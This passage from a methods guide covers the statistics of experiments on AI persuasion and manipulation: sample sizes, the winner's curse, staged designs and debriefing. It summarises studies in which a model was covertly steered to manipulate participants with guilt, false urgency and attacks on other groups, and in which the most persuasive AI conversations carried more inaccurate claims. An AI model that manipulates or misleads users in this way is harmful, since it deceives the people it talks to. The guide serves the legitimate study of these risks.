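| No correction | 5 | Does this one tactic, chosen in advance, differ from the basic prompt? |
| Bonferroni | 1 | Which differences can the team claim with little risk of even one false positive? |
| Holm | 2 | The same question as Bonferroni |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 4 | Which tactics deserve a second test? |

*A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) describes using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure in an experiment that compared 22 text-message treatments with a common control group. The procedure suits that design because it remains valid when the errors in the comparisons are positively correlated, as they are when the comparisons share a control group. Some of the 28 pairs have negatively correlated errors, so the procedure is not strictly guaranteed to be valid for a test of every pair.

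Choosing a few contrasts in advance is often best, because a contrast can combine several tactics. If four of the eight tactics rely on information and four on emotion or identity, the team can compare the two groups' averages. Detecting a 2-point difference takes only 250 people per tactic. The result does not show which of the four information tactics is best.

In a safety test, a strict correction for multiple comparisons makes a dangerous tactic easier to miss. A team screening for danger could use Benjamini–Hochberg, or no correction, and follow up whatever it finds. Showing that all eight tactics have effects below some limit needs no correction, because every tactic must pass its own test. But if each test has 80% power and the results are independent, all eight will pass only 17% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about twice as many people.

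### How large to make the control group

When several tactics share one control group, error in the control average affects every comparison, so the control group should be larger than the others. With n people per tactic and c in the control group, each comparison has a variance of SD² × (1/n + 1/c). For k tactics and a fixed total of kn + c people, the variance is smallest when

c = √k × n.

With eight tactics, the control group should be about 2.8 times as large as each tactic's group. The table shows three ways to divide 10,000 people, with a residual SD of 16.

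| Design | People per tactic | Control group | Standard error, tactic against control | Standard error, tactic against tactic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 1,111 | 1,111 | 0.68 points | 0.68 points |
| Control group √8 times as large | 924 | 2,612 | 0.61 points | 0.74 points |
| No control group | 1,250 | – | – | 0.64 points |

The larger control group gives a better estimate of whether each tactic works but makes the ranking of tactics less precise. A team that only wants a ranking does best without a control group. If control participants cost less because they do not chat, the rule becomes √(k × cost ratio). At the earlier example prices of $2.80 for a chat participant and $1 for a control participant, the control group should be 4.7 times as large as each tactic group.

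In *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (2024), Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues tested ways of reducing Americans' hostility to the other party and their support for undemocratic practices and political violence. The main control group had 5,601 of the 32,059 participants, about 5.5 times as many as the average treatment group, which is close to the ratio of 5 that the √k rule gives for 25 treatments.

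Their results also show why a team should choose its main outcome in advance. A message telling people they belong to an "exhausted majority" came second at reducing hostility to the other party but near the bottom at reducing support for undemocratic practices. Measuring three outcomes and reporting whichever has the clearest winner triples the number of comparisons.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

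Suppose eight tactics are equally good and each tactic's average has a standard error of 1.5 points, which takes about 115 people per tactic with a residual SD of 16. The highest of the eight averages will typically be about 1.42 standard errors too high, so the apparent winner will look about 2.1 points better than it is. The gap between the highest and lowest will average 4.3 points by chance alone, more than the 3.8 points between the best and worst of the eight instructions in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

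Choosing the tactic with the highest estimate favours tactics whose estimates are too high by chance, which statisticians call the winner's curse. It resembles the exaggeration in significant results from small pilots, but it happens even if the team ignores significance. With 25 equally effective tactics, the highest estimate would be about 3 points too high.

The winner's curse is weaker when tactics really differ. If their true effects have an SD of 1.2 points, as those eight instructions did, the apparent winner of the same small experiment will on average seem 2.7 points better than the typical tactic but actually be 1.1 points better. The truly best of the eight would be 1.7 points better. Picking the apparent winner is still worthwhile, but the team should expect a smaller advantage than it measured.

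### Shrinking the estimates and testing the winner again

Duckworth and Milkman recommend adjusting the winner's estimate downwards with a method such as James–Stein shrinkage, which moves every estimate towards the common average. Suppose the estimated effects of eight tactics are 12.0, 10.5, 9.8, 9.3, 8.7, 7.9, 7.3 and 6.5 points. They average 9.0, and the squared distances from that average add up to 22.4. If each tactic's average has a standard error of 1.5, the share of each distance to keep is

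1 − (8 − 3) × 1.5² / 22.4 = 0.50.

The winner's estimate falls from 12.0 to 10.5 points, and the weakest tactic's estimate rises from 6.5 to 7.8. The adjustment is this large because sampling error alone would produce squared distances totaling about 15.8, so most of the spread could be luck. If the formula gives a negative number, the team sets it to zero and treats all the tactics as equally good.

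Shrinkage barely changes estimates from large experiments. With about 10,000 conversations per instruction, it would reduce the estimated advantage of facts and evidence over the average instruction by only about 0.03 points.

Shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged when all groups are the same size, but otherwise it moves estimates from smaller groups further toward the average, so a tactic that ranked first by luck in a small group may lose its place. Shrinkage also assumes that the tactics have similar effects. If seven are variations on storytelling and one is completely different, the method may pull a real outlier too close to the rest. It also cannot correct an error in the control average, which shifts all the estimated effects together.

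A fresh sample avoids these problems because luck in the first experiment doesn't affect new people's answers. The team needs only one comparison, such as the winner against the basic prompt, so it can detect a 2-point difference with 1,000 people in each group without correcting for multiple comparisons. It should report the new estimate separately, because pooling 115 people from the first experiment with 1,000 new ones would still make the average about 0.2 points too high if the eight tactics were equally good.

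In a text-message experiment that Duckworth and Milkman describe, researchers randomly assigned nearly 700,000 Walmart pharmacy customers to a control group or to one of 22 treatments encouraging flu vaccination. The most successful treatment told people that a vaccine was "waiting for you". Two additional studies, on flu and COVID-19 vaccination, supported similar wording. Together, these results are better evidence for the wording than first place among 22 treatments alone.

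### The most persuasive combination

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model, its training and its use of personal information as well as its instructions. Their third experiment crossed four models with eight instructions, each with and without a reward model, making 64 combinations with roughly 300 conversations each. If all 64 had been equally persuasive, chance alone would have made the highest estimate about 2 points larger than the true effect.

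To avoid this, the team separated the data used for choosing from the data used for measuring. It fitted a random forest, a prediction method that averages many decision trees, to one part of the data to predict how far each combination of model, instruction, training and personalisation would move people. The team used these predictions to rank conversations in the rest of the data, and repeated the process until every conversation had a prediction based only on other conversations. It then selected the 500 conversations with the highest predictions and measured how far the people in them had actually moved.

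The selected conversations had a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. Among people who initially disagreed, the effect was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2. The selected conversations contained 22.5 checkable claims on average, four times the usual number, and 30% of these were inaccurate, compared with 16% overall.

The method guards against the winner's curse because participants who happened to give a high final answer did not make their own conversations more likely to be selected. If the forest had learned only noise, the 500 selected participants would have moved about as far as everyone else. Selecting the 500 who had moved furthest would instead have given a very large but meaningless figure.

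An average over 500 people is still fairly uncertain. With a residual SD of 16, its standard error is 16/√500, or 0.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 14.5 to 17.3, not counting the smaller error from the control group. If half of the 500 initially disagreed, the figure of 26.1 has a margin of error of about 2 points.

That interval easily includes the 15.5 points that GPT-4.5 achieved with the facts-and-evidence instruction, so most of the gain may come from using a strong model and telling it to give facts. The reward model and personal information may add little. The 500 conversations could also come from several combinations that the forest rated highly, so 15.9 points may not be the effect of any single one. Comparing the result with 9.4 points also makes the gain look larger, because that average includes weak models. Hackenburg and colleagues put the starting point for leading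 models at 10.6 points.

The participants, issues and models were the same in both parts of the data, so a separate experiment would still be needed to show that the advantage carries over to new ones.

### Dropping weak tactics early

A staged design tests every tactic on a few people, drops the weakest and assigns the remaining participants to the others. Suppose one of eight tactics is 2 points better than the other seven, which are equally effective. The team drops the four lowest-scoring tactics after the first stage and continues until each remaining tactic has been tested on 1,000 people. Testing all eight on that many would take 8,000 people. The table assumes a residual SD of 16.

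| People per tactic before dropping | Total people | Saving | Chance of dropping the best tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4,200 | 48% | 21% |
| 100 | 4,400 | 45% | 13% |
| 250 | 5,000 | 38% | 4% |
| 500 | 6,000 | 25% | under 1% |

Dropping tactics after 50 people instead of 250 saves only another 800 participants but makes the team about five times as likely to discard the best one. Pilot studies have the same problem because researchers use a small first sample to decide which tactics to study further.

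Keeping a fixed number of tactics after the first stage is better than dropping every tactic that does not differ significantly from the control group. If the first stage is small, all eight tactics could fail that test even if they work, leaving none to go forward.

Staged designs also bias simple averages. If all eight tactics are equally persuasive and the team drops the four with the lowest averages after 250 people each, the remaining tactics' first-stage averages will be about 0.7 points too high. New data shrink this error to about 0.2 points by the end. The dropped tactics' averages will stay about 0.7 points too low because the team collects no more data on them. The team should therefore report that these tactics were tested only in the first stage, and should not call them harmless.

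Using only second-stage data removes the selection bias in the survivors' estimates. But if the team then picks the best of the four, the winner's curse inflates that tactic's estimate by about 0.6 points when the four are equally good.

An adaptive design adjusts assignment continuously, so that each new participant is more likely to get a tactic that has done well so far. Duckworth and Milkman suggest this for future megastudies, though they note that many partner organisations have struggled even with ordinary random assignment. Simple averages from adaptive designs tend to be too low, because a tactic with a lucky start gets more participants, who correct the error, while one with an unlucky start gets few and keeps its low average. Analysts can correct for this by giving more weight to participants whose assignment was unlikely, provided every tactic keeps a reasonable chance of selection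 throughout.

In both designs, if most people recruited at the weekend or after the developer updates the model are assigned to the winning tactic, a comparison of overall averages mixes the tactic's effect with the effect of the recruitment date. The team should therefore compare people recruited in the same period, and keep assigning some to the control group or the basic prompt until recruitment ends.

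### Whether experts can pick the winner in advance

Large experiments on behaviour give little support for asking experts to shorten the list before recruiting anyone, though doing so could save even more. Milkman and colleagues (2021), in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, tested ways of getting members of an American gym chain to exercise more, and impartial judges failed to predict which programmes would be most effective. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by 9% to 27%, and the best offered a small reward for returning after a missed workout.

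Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, reanalysed forecasts for this and four other studies. For the 53 gym programmes, 90 practitioners from behavioural science companies predicted an average of 2.5 extra visits a week, but the actual average was about one every six weeks. For the flu messages, 24 professors and graduate students predicted 4.5 extra vaccinations per 100 people, but the actual figure was 2.1. In both cases, a forecast of no effect for every treatment had smaller squared errors than the experts' forecasts.

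These scores measure how well experts predict the size of effects, not how well they identify the most effective programme. Someone who ranked all 53 programmes perfectly but overestimated every effect fifteenfold would still score worse than someone who assumed no effect. Bowen's results are therefore a stronger reason to avoid expert guesses when calculating sample size than when choosing the best programme. A guess that is 15 times too high gives a sample 225 times too small. In another of the studies, even specialists who had run more than five trials of such programmes overestimated effects by 2.2 percentage points.

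Experts may be better at predicting effects on attitudes, which are closer to what a persuasion test measures. In a forecasting exercise linked to *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, a tournament of interventions in 63 countries, academics predicted effects on beliefs and policy support better than the general public did. Neither group accurately predicted effects on behaviour. But researchers relying on theory have been wrong about AI persuasion too, as Argyle and colleagues were about the motivational interview.

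Voelkel and colleagues gave experts a less demanding role, having a panel of 29 academics and practitioners help choose 25 of 252 proposals to test. Of these 25, 23 significantly reduced hostility to the other party, but only six reduced support for undemocratic practices and five reduced support for political violence. No one tested the 227 rejected proposals, so some may have been better than those chosen.

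A team can find out how well its experts predict results by collecting their forecasts before it sees any data. For *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*, researchers collecting forecasts from laypeople showed them nine sets of text messages, told them the control group's vaccination rate and excluded the 17 of 216 who failed a comprehension check. Stating the control group's result gives every forecaster the same starting point. In a persuasion test, the team should also ask forecasters to rank the tactics, because a forecaster who overestimates every effect may still know which tactic is strongest.

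## Measuring manipulation, behaviour and lasting change

Measuring whether people act, or whether their opinions stay changed, usually takes many more participants than asking for their opinion right after the persuasion attempt. An action such as signing a petition gives a yes-or-no result, which carries less information than a rating from 0 to 100. Lasting change is hard to measure because most of the effect fades. In one recent study, the effect of an AI conversation fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over 5 to 10 months. Detecting the smaller effect takes about 46 times as many people (12.9/1.9 squared).

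### Yes-or-no actions

If a share p of people take an action, their yes-or-no answers have an SD of 100 × √(p(1 − p)) points. That is 30 points when 10% act and 50 points when half do. To detect a rise from p₁ to p₂ with 80% power, a team needs

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Detecting a rise from 10% to 11% in the share of people who sign a petition takes about 14,750 people per group. Detecting a 1-point shift in an attitude score takes only about 4,010 per group if the residual SD is 16 after adjusting for people's initial answers, which predict much of their final ones. Researchers can't ask people to sign a petition both before and after the exposure, so they have to adjust for weaker predictors of signing, such as how willing people say they are to help.

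| Share who act without persuasion | People per group to detect a rise of 1 point | People per group to detect a rise of one-tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3,820 | 80,700 |
| 10% | 14,750 | 14,750 |
| 50% | 39,200 | 1,560 |

Rare actions are probably harder to study than they appear in the second column. They look easier there because their SD is smaller, but persuasion is unlikely to add as many percentage points to an action that 2% of people take as to one that half of them take. If a tactic raises both rates by a tenth of their starting values, studying the rarer action takes about 50 times as many participants.

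### Google DeepMind's study of harmful manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues measured beliefs and actions. They ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). Participants rated an opinion from 0 to 100, then either turned over information cards or had a conversation of at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers always gave the model a covert goal. Under explicit steering, they also instructed it to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. Under non-explicit steering, they instructed it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

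After a final rating, participants made two decisions that seemed to have real consequences. On public policy, they could sign a petition and donate part of a small bonus to a campaign group. In finance, they could ask to see an adviser and invest extra bonus money. In health, they could ask to see an adviser and spend some of their bonus on a trial of a food supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

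The team also turned the belief ratings into yes-or-no outcomes. A belief counted as strengthened if it moved at least halfway to the nearer end of the scale, and as flipped if it crossed the midpoint towards the model's position. A move from 45 to 55 therefore counted as a flip, but a move from 5 to 45 did not. These outcomes are easy to understand but reduce statistical power. If ratings follow a bell curve centred on the midpoint, comparing the shares of people above the midpoint requires 57% more participants than comparing average ratings with the same power.

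The table combines the three countries. The last column gives the smallest difference between the two versions of the model that a single comparison would detect with 80% power, before correction for multiple tests.

| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering | Detectable difference between the two versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 7.6 points |
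| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | 8.7 points |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 5.6 points |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 4.1 points |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 7.7 points |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | 8.5 points |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | 4.6 points |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 5.7 points |
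| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 8.1 points |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | 8.9 points |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | 5.0 points |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 3.7 points |

The model had its largest effects in finance. Akbulut and colleagues found that explicit steering multiplied the odds of a strengthened financial belief by 4.76 (interval 3.65 to 6.21). For petition signing, the odds ratio was 1.34, a rise from 34% to 40%.

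Some of the null results are weak evidence that the model had no effect. On public policy, both versions of the model raised donations by about 2.5 points over the cards. This was not significant, but the study could reliably detect only rises of about 4 points or more. In health, neither version had a clear effect on actions. Health participants also rated the chatbot as less knowledgeable and more repetitive than participants in the other two topics did, so the model may have argued badly.

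#### What each country's study could detect

Each of the nine studies divided its participants roughly equally among the three conditions, so its results were much less precise than the combined results. The next table gives the smallest difference between two conditions that each study could detect with 80% power. The belief column assumes that half the participants count towards a given belief outcome and that about half of those change their belief.

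| Study | Participants | Detectable difference in an action that 20% take | Detectable difference in a belief outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, UK | 1,217 | 7.9 points | 13.9 points |
| Policy, US | 1,362 | 7.4 points | 13.1 points |
| Policy, India | 1,024 | 8.6 points | 15.2 points |
| Finance, UK | 1,206 | 7.9 points | 14.0 points |
| Finance, US | 1,203 | 7.9 points | 14.0 points |
| Finance, India | 900 | 9.1 points | 16.2 points |
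| Health, UK | 1,167 | 8.0 points | 14.2 points |
| Health, US | 1,184 | 8.0 points | 14.1 points |
| Health, India | 838 | 9.5 points | 16.8 points |

Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in only five of 12. Participants in India were more likely to take the actions on public policy and health, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. On public policy, Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their beliefs and to donate.

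These comparisons combine all three conditions, including the cards, so they don't show that the AI manipulated people more in one country than in another. If people in India are more willing to sign a petition whatever they read, India will have a higher signing rate even if the AI has the same effect everywhere. Testing whether the AI's effect differs between countries requires a test of the interaction between country and condition. For petition signing in the UK and India, the AI's effects would have to differ by about 14 points for the study to detect the difference reliably, and the effect was only 5 to 7 points across the three countries.

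#### Whether more manipulative cues mean more success

Another LLM checked the public policy conversations for eight manipulative cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of the model's replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. (In simulated conversations, the rates were 64.5% and 22.3%.) Although the explicitly steered model used cues more often, none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two versions.

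The wide interval around the estimate weakens this evidence. Explicit steering got 1.6 percentage points more people to sign the petition than non-explicit steering did, with an interval from −2.4 to 5.5. Non-explicit steering raised signing by 5.2 points over the cards, so the extra cues could have doubled that gain or removed almost half of it. Detecting a 2-point gain in signing would take about 9,400 people per version, nearly eight times as many as the study had.

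Limited precision could also explain much of the inconsistency across the three subjects. Explicit steering had the higher success rate in all 12 comparisons in the first table, but only three differences were significant: strengthened beliefs in finance and both belief outcomes in health. If the true effect of explicit steering were 3 points on every outcome, about four of the 12 differences would be significant on average.

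The 14-point difference in flipped health beliefs, with an interval from about 8 to 21, is hard to explain by chance. The other 11 differences are compatible with a single gain of about 1.7 points. This calculation is rough, because the same people contribute to several outcomes and removing the most extreme result makes the rest look more alike. Still, the data fit a small general benefit from explicit steering, plus a much larger one for people who initially preferred the other health supplement, better than they fit no benefit at all.

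Akbulut and colleagues also compared individual conversations. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, while maligning other groups and casting doubt on people's sources of information were associated with more. Which cues the model used could depend on the conversation, so appeals to fear may have appeared mainly when someone was already resisting. The LLM judge agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on difficult examples, and such errors make real correlations look weaker. With a perfect judge, the study could detect a correlation of 0.06 in its roughly 2,400 AI conversations on public policy. If the judge's errors halved every correlation, the true correlation would have to be 0.12 to be detected.

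Researchers would need to assign a cue at random to isolate its effect. Even the two versions of the model differed in more than their cues, since only one had instructions not to deceive.

### Whether attitude change predicts action

A test of attitudes could replace a more expensive test of behaviour if the same tactics worked best for both. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* describes two experiments on this question with 14,779 British adults. In each experiment, an AI tried to persuade participants to sign one of about eight real petitions, on subjects such as child poverty and facial recognition. A signature counted only if the participant opened a separate website and entered a name and email address.

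The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, effects large enough to detect easily. The first experiment also raised donations by 4.9% of the bonus on offer. Differences between tactics were much smaller. In the second experiment, which had about 1,000 people for each of eight tactics, the effects on signing ranged from 16.2 to 23.7 points. Two groups of 1,000 can reliably detect a difference of about 6 points if half the people sign, so the experiment could separate the best tactic from the worst but not rank those in between.

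The team found no significant correlation between a condition's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight tactics of the second. With so few conditions, these estimates are imprecise. The approximate intervals run from −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment and from −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. Even combined, the results are compatible with a correlation of about 0.5, so they are evidence against a close relationship between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour, but they do not rule out a moderate one.

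The results for individual tactics are more convincing. Giving information about the issue was among the best tactics for raising support for the petition but the worst of the eight at getting people to sign it. People's impression that they had learned something also correlated strongly with attitude change (0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments) but not with signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

Attitudes changed mainly among participants who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. A team that recruits only opponents, because they have the most room to change their minds, could therefore miss most of a tactic's effect on behaviour.

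### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade for a living or compete at it. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants discussed a British policy by text with either a person or an AI, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

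The AI was more persuasive than every group of human persuaders, even though most of these people competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They also chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Conversations | AI's advantage in points (95% interval) |
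|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | 1,108 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Best laypeople from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 993 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 1,030 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 975 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The team did not use a power calculation but recruited as many people as its time and budget allowed, aiming for about 1,000 conversations per human group. The intervals show that this was enough to detect differences of a little over 2 points. Only 19 canvassers took part, but this adds little uncertainty if they differed in skill as little as the other human persuaders did. The team estimated that true effects in the other groups combined had an SD of 0.7 points. If the same is true of canvassers, testing only 19 adds 0.16 points of uncertainty to their average.

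The fourth experiment measured real donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give the charity. People who talked to the AI gave 14.7 pence more than those who talked to a canvasser (interval 11.3 to 18.1 pence).

The team describes the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers, based on effects of 21.3 and 6.6 pence compared with the control group. This ratio is much less certain than the 14.7-pence difference. The canvassers' effect could be between 1.5 and 11.6 pence, partly because the control group had only 341 people. If the difference is right, the AI could be between about twice and 11 times as effective.

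Donations also vary more than attitudes. The published interval implies an SD of about 43 pence, compared with a residual SD of about 16 points in the earlier attitude experiments. Detecting a 2-pence difference would therefore take about seven times as many people as detecting a 2-point difference.

### Effects after months

Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first of their 2025 experiments a month later. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, or 3 to 4 points. They calculated these percentages using only people who answered both times, who may have been more or less persuadable than those who didn't return. Detecting the remaining effect takes roughly six to eight times as many people as detecting the original one.

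The study of expert persuaders had a longer gap before its follow-up. In September 2026, the researchers contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people from the three attitude experiments responded, about 69% of those who had taken part. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9). The AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than the humans (0.5 to 2.4). The researchers did not preregister this follow-up.

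Persuasion seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If an effect shrank to 40% of its size each month, only about 1% would remain after five months, but about 15% of the AI's effect remained after 5 to 10 months. The two studies used different models and issues, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The 46-fold increase in sample size given at the start of this section assumes that people's initial answers predict their answers months later as well as they predict those in the immediate test. They probably don't. If the correlation falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the increase becomes 82-fold. If 31% of people also fail to return, the team has to recruit about 120 times as many participants as the immediate test needs. This is still feasible for a large effect, because the immediate test needs only about 25 people per group to detect 12.9 points.

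Comparing tactics after a delay is much harder. The table's figures are based on the assumption that the 2.3-point advantage of facts and evidence fades in proportion to the overall effect and that the residual SD stays at 16.

| Time of measurement | Share of effect left | Advantage of facts and evidence | People per tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 100% | 2.3 points | 770 |
| After one month | 40% | 0.9 points | 4,800 |
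| After 5 to 10 months | 15% | 0.3 points | 34,000 |

A team could reduce the cost by measuring the immediate effects of many tactics and following up only the strongest few. It would then miss a tactic whose effect starts small but lasts.

### Null results that differ in strength

The expert study produced several results close to zero. They support very different conclusions because their intervals exclude different effects.

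| Comparison | Difference (95% interval) | Detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| AI at human speed and length, compared with coached debaters | 0.0 (−1.7 to 1.6) | 2.4 points |
| Debaters after coaching, compared with before | +1.0 (−0.5 to 2.5) | 2.1 points |
| Human persuaders after 5 to 10 months, compared with control | +0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 2.1 points |
| AI compared with canvassers, donations after 4.5 months | +1.4 (−2.2 to 5.0) | 5.1 pence |

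The team slowed the AI down by making it write messages of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. Without these limits, it averaged 294 words, replied in under a second and beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points. The interval for the slower version excludes an advantage of 2 points or more. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation, which fits the team's view that the AI wins by supplying more information. But they changed the length, speed and content of the messages together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

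The coaching result is much weaker. Before trying again, 43 of the debaters spent about eight hours studying their old conversations and what the AI would have written in their place. The interval includes a gain of 2.5 points, which would be a worthwhile improvement on the 8.3 points the debaters managed before. If coaching added 1 point, this comparison had only a 26% chance of detecting it, and 80% power would require almost five times as many conversations. The experiment also compared debaters only before and after coaching, with no group that returned uncoached.

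The follow-up shows that most of the human persuaders' effect faded, but it does not establish that human persuasion disappears while AI persuasion lasts. If the human persuaders had kept 15% of their effect, as the AI did, about 1.1 points would have remained, and the study had only a 28% chance of detecting that.

The later donation result has the widest interval. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another £1 about four and a half months after the conversation and found no detectable effect from either the AI or the canvassers. The interval rules out a remaining advantage for the AI larger than about a third of the original 14.7 pence. If 15% of the advantage remained, as with attitudes, the difference would be about 2 pence, and the follow-up had about a one in five chance of detecting it.

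### How many people to expose

A larger test of manipulation exposes more people to it, but a test that is too small exposes people without producing a conclusive result. An equivalence test with bounds of ±2 points and an SD of 16 needs about 1,100 exposed people. Twenty pilots with 50 exposed people each would expose almost as many people to manipulation, and each pilot would be inconclusive on its own.

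A team can expose fewer people to a persuasion tactic without losing precision by enlarging the control group. For example, 750 exposed people and 1,500 controls give the same precision as 1,000 of each. This exposes a quarter fewer people and adds only 250 participants to the study overall. Exposing 600 people would require 3,000 controls, and no control group is large enough to maintain that precision with fewer than 500 exposed people.

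Researchers can also make the exposure less harmful. Akbulut and colleagues argue that deliberately causing real harm in an experiment is indefensible, so they used invented products and small sums of money. An ethics committee chaired by independent academics oversaw the work. The low stakes limit the conclusions, because people may guard their savings more carefully than a $1 bonus, and a larger sample cannot solve that problem.

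#### Debriefing

Akbulut and colleagues ended each session with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that participants had understood it. This is more thorough than a paragraph that people can skip, and thoroughness matters more when a study has invented charities and health products.

Debriefing people doesn't necessarily undo the persuasion. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues debriefed participants straight after the conversation, but over a third of the effect remained a month later. Researchers who expose people to false claims should therefore correct each claim and then measure the opinion again. Showing that the remaining effect is within 2 points of zero takes about as many people as the original equivalence test, so a small study can't establish that its debriefing worked. Some actions also need their own remedy. For example, if a participant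 signs a real petition, a debriefing doesn't withdraw the name and email address already sent to the campaign group.

Debriefing also makes lasting change harder to interpret. A follow-up after the debriefing measures only the persuasion that survives the correction, which is probably less than would last outside the experiment. Delaying the debriefing for months would give a more accurate estimate but leave people misled in the meantime. For harmful claims, it is better to debrief immediately and accept an estimate that is probably too low.

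#### Stopping rules

A stopping rule sets in advance when a team will look at the data and what result would end the study. Without one, a team that tests its data five times at the usual 5% level and stops at the first significant result has about a 14% chance of a false positive. The O'Brien–Fleming rule avoids this by requiring much stronger evidence early on. With one check halfway through, the estimate must be at least 2.80 standard errors from zero to stop the study, and at least 1.98 to count as significant at the end.

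This rule protects participants best when a tactic is unexpectedly powerful. A study with 80% power has about a 21% chance of stopping halfway if the true effect is the size the team planned for. If the effect is twice that size, the chance is 88%, and stopping means half of the planned participants never face the tactic. The estimate from a study that stops early tends to be too high, and the team should say so when reporting it.

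If the team stops because the halfway result isn't significant, it will repeat the problem of the small pilot. If the aim is reassurance, the team should continue until the interval is narrow enough to exclude a harmful effect, or until it is clear that even the full sample could not do so.

Harm to participants needs a separate rule, because waiting for a statistically significant number of injuries would be indefensible. The team can decide in advance which events will pause recruitment, such as serious distress or an attempt to buy a fictitious supplement. A pilot with no serious harm is little evidence that a larger study will be safe. If one person in 3,000 suffers serious harm, there is a 97% chance that a pilot of 100 people will have no cases, but a study of 10,000 will have about three on average.

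Large experiments can also help people build more persuasive systems. The UK AI Security Institute does not let Hackenburg and colleagues share most of their transcripts, partly because conversations labelled with their persuasive effect could serve as training data. Publishing only measurements calculated from the conversations still lets other researchers check the main results.
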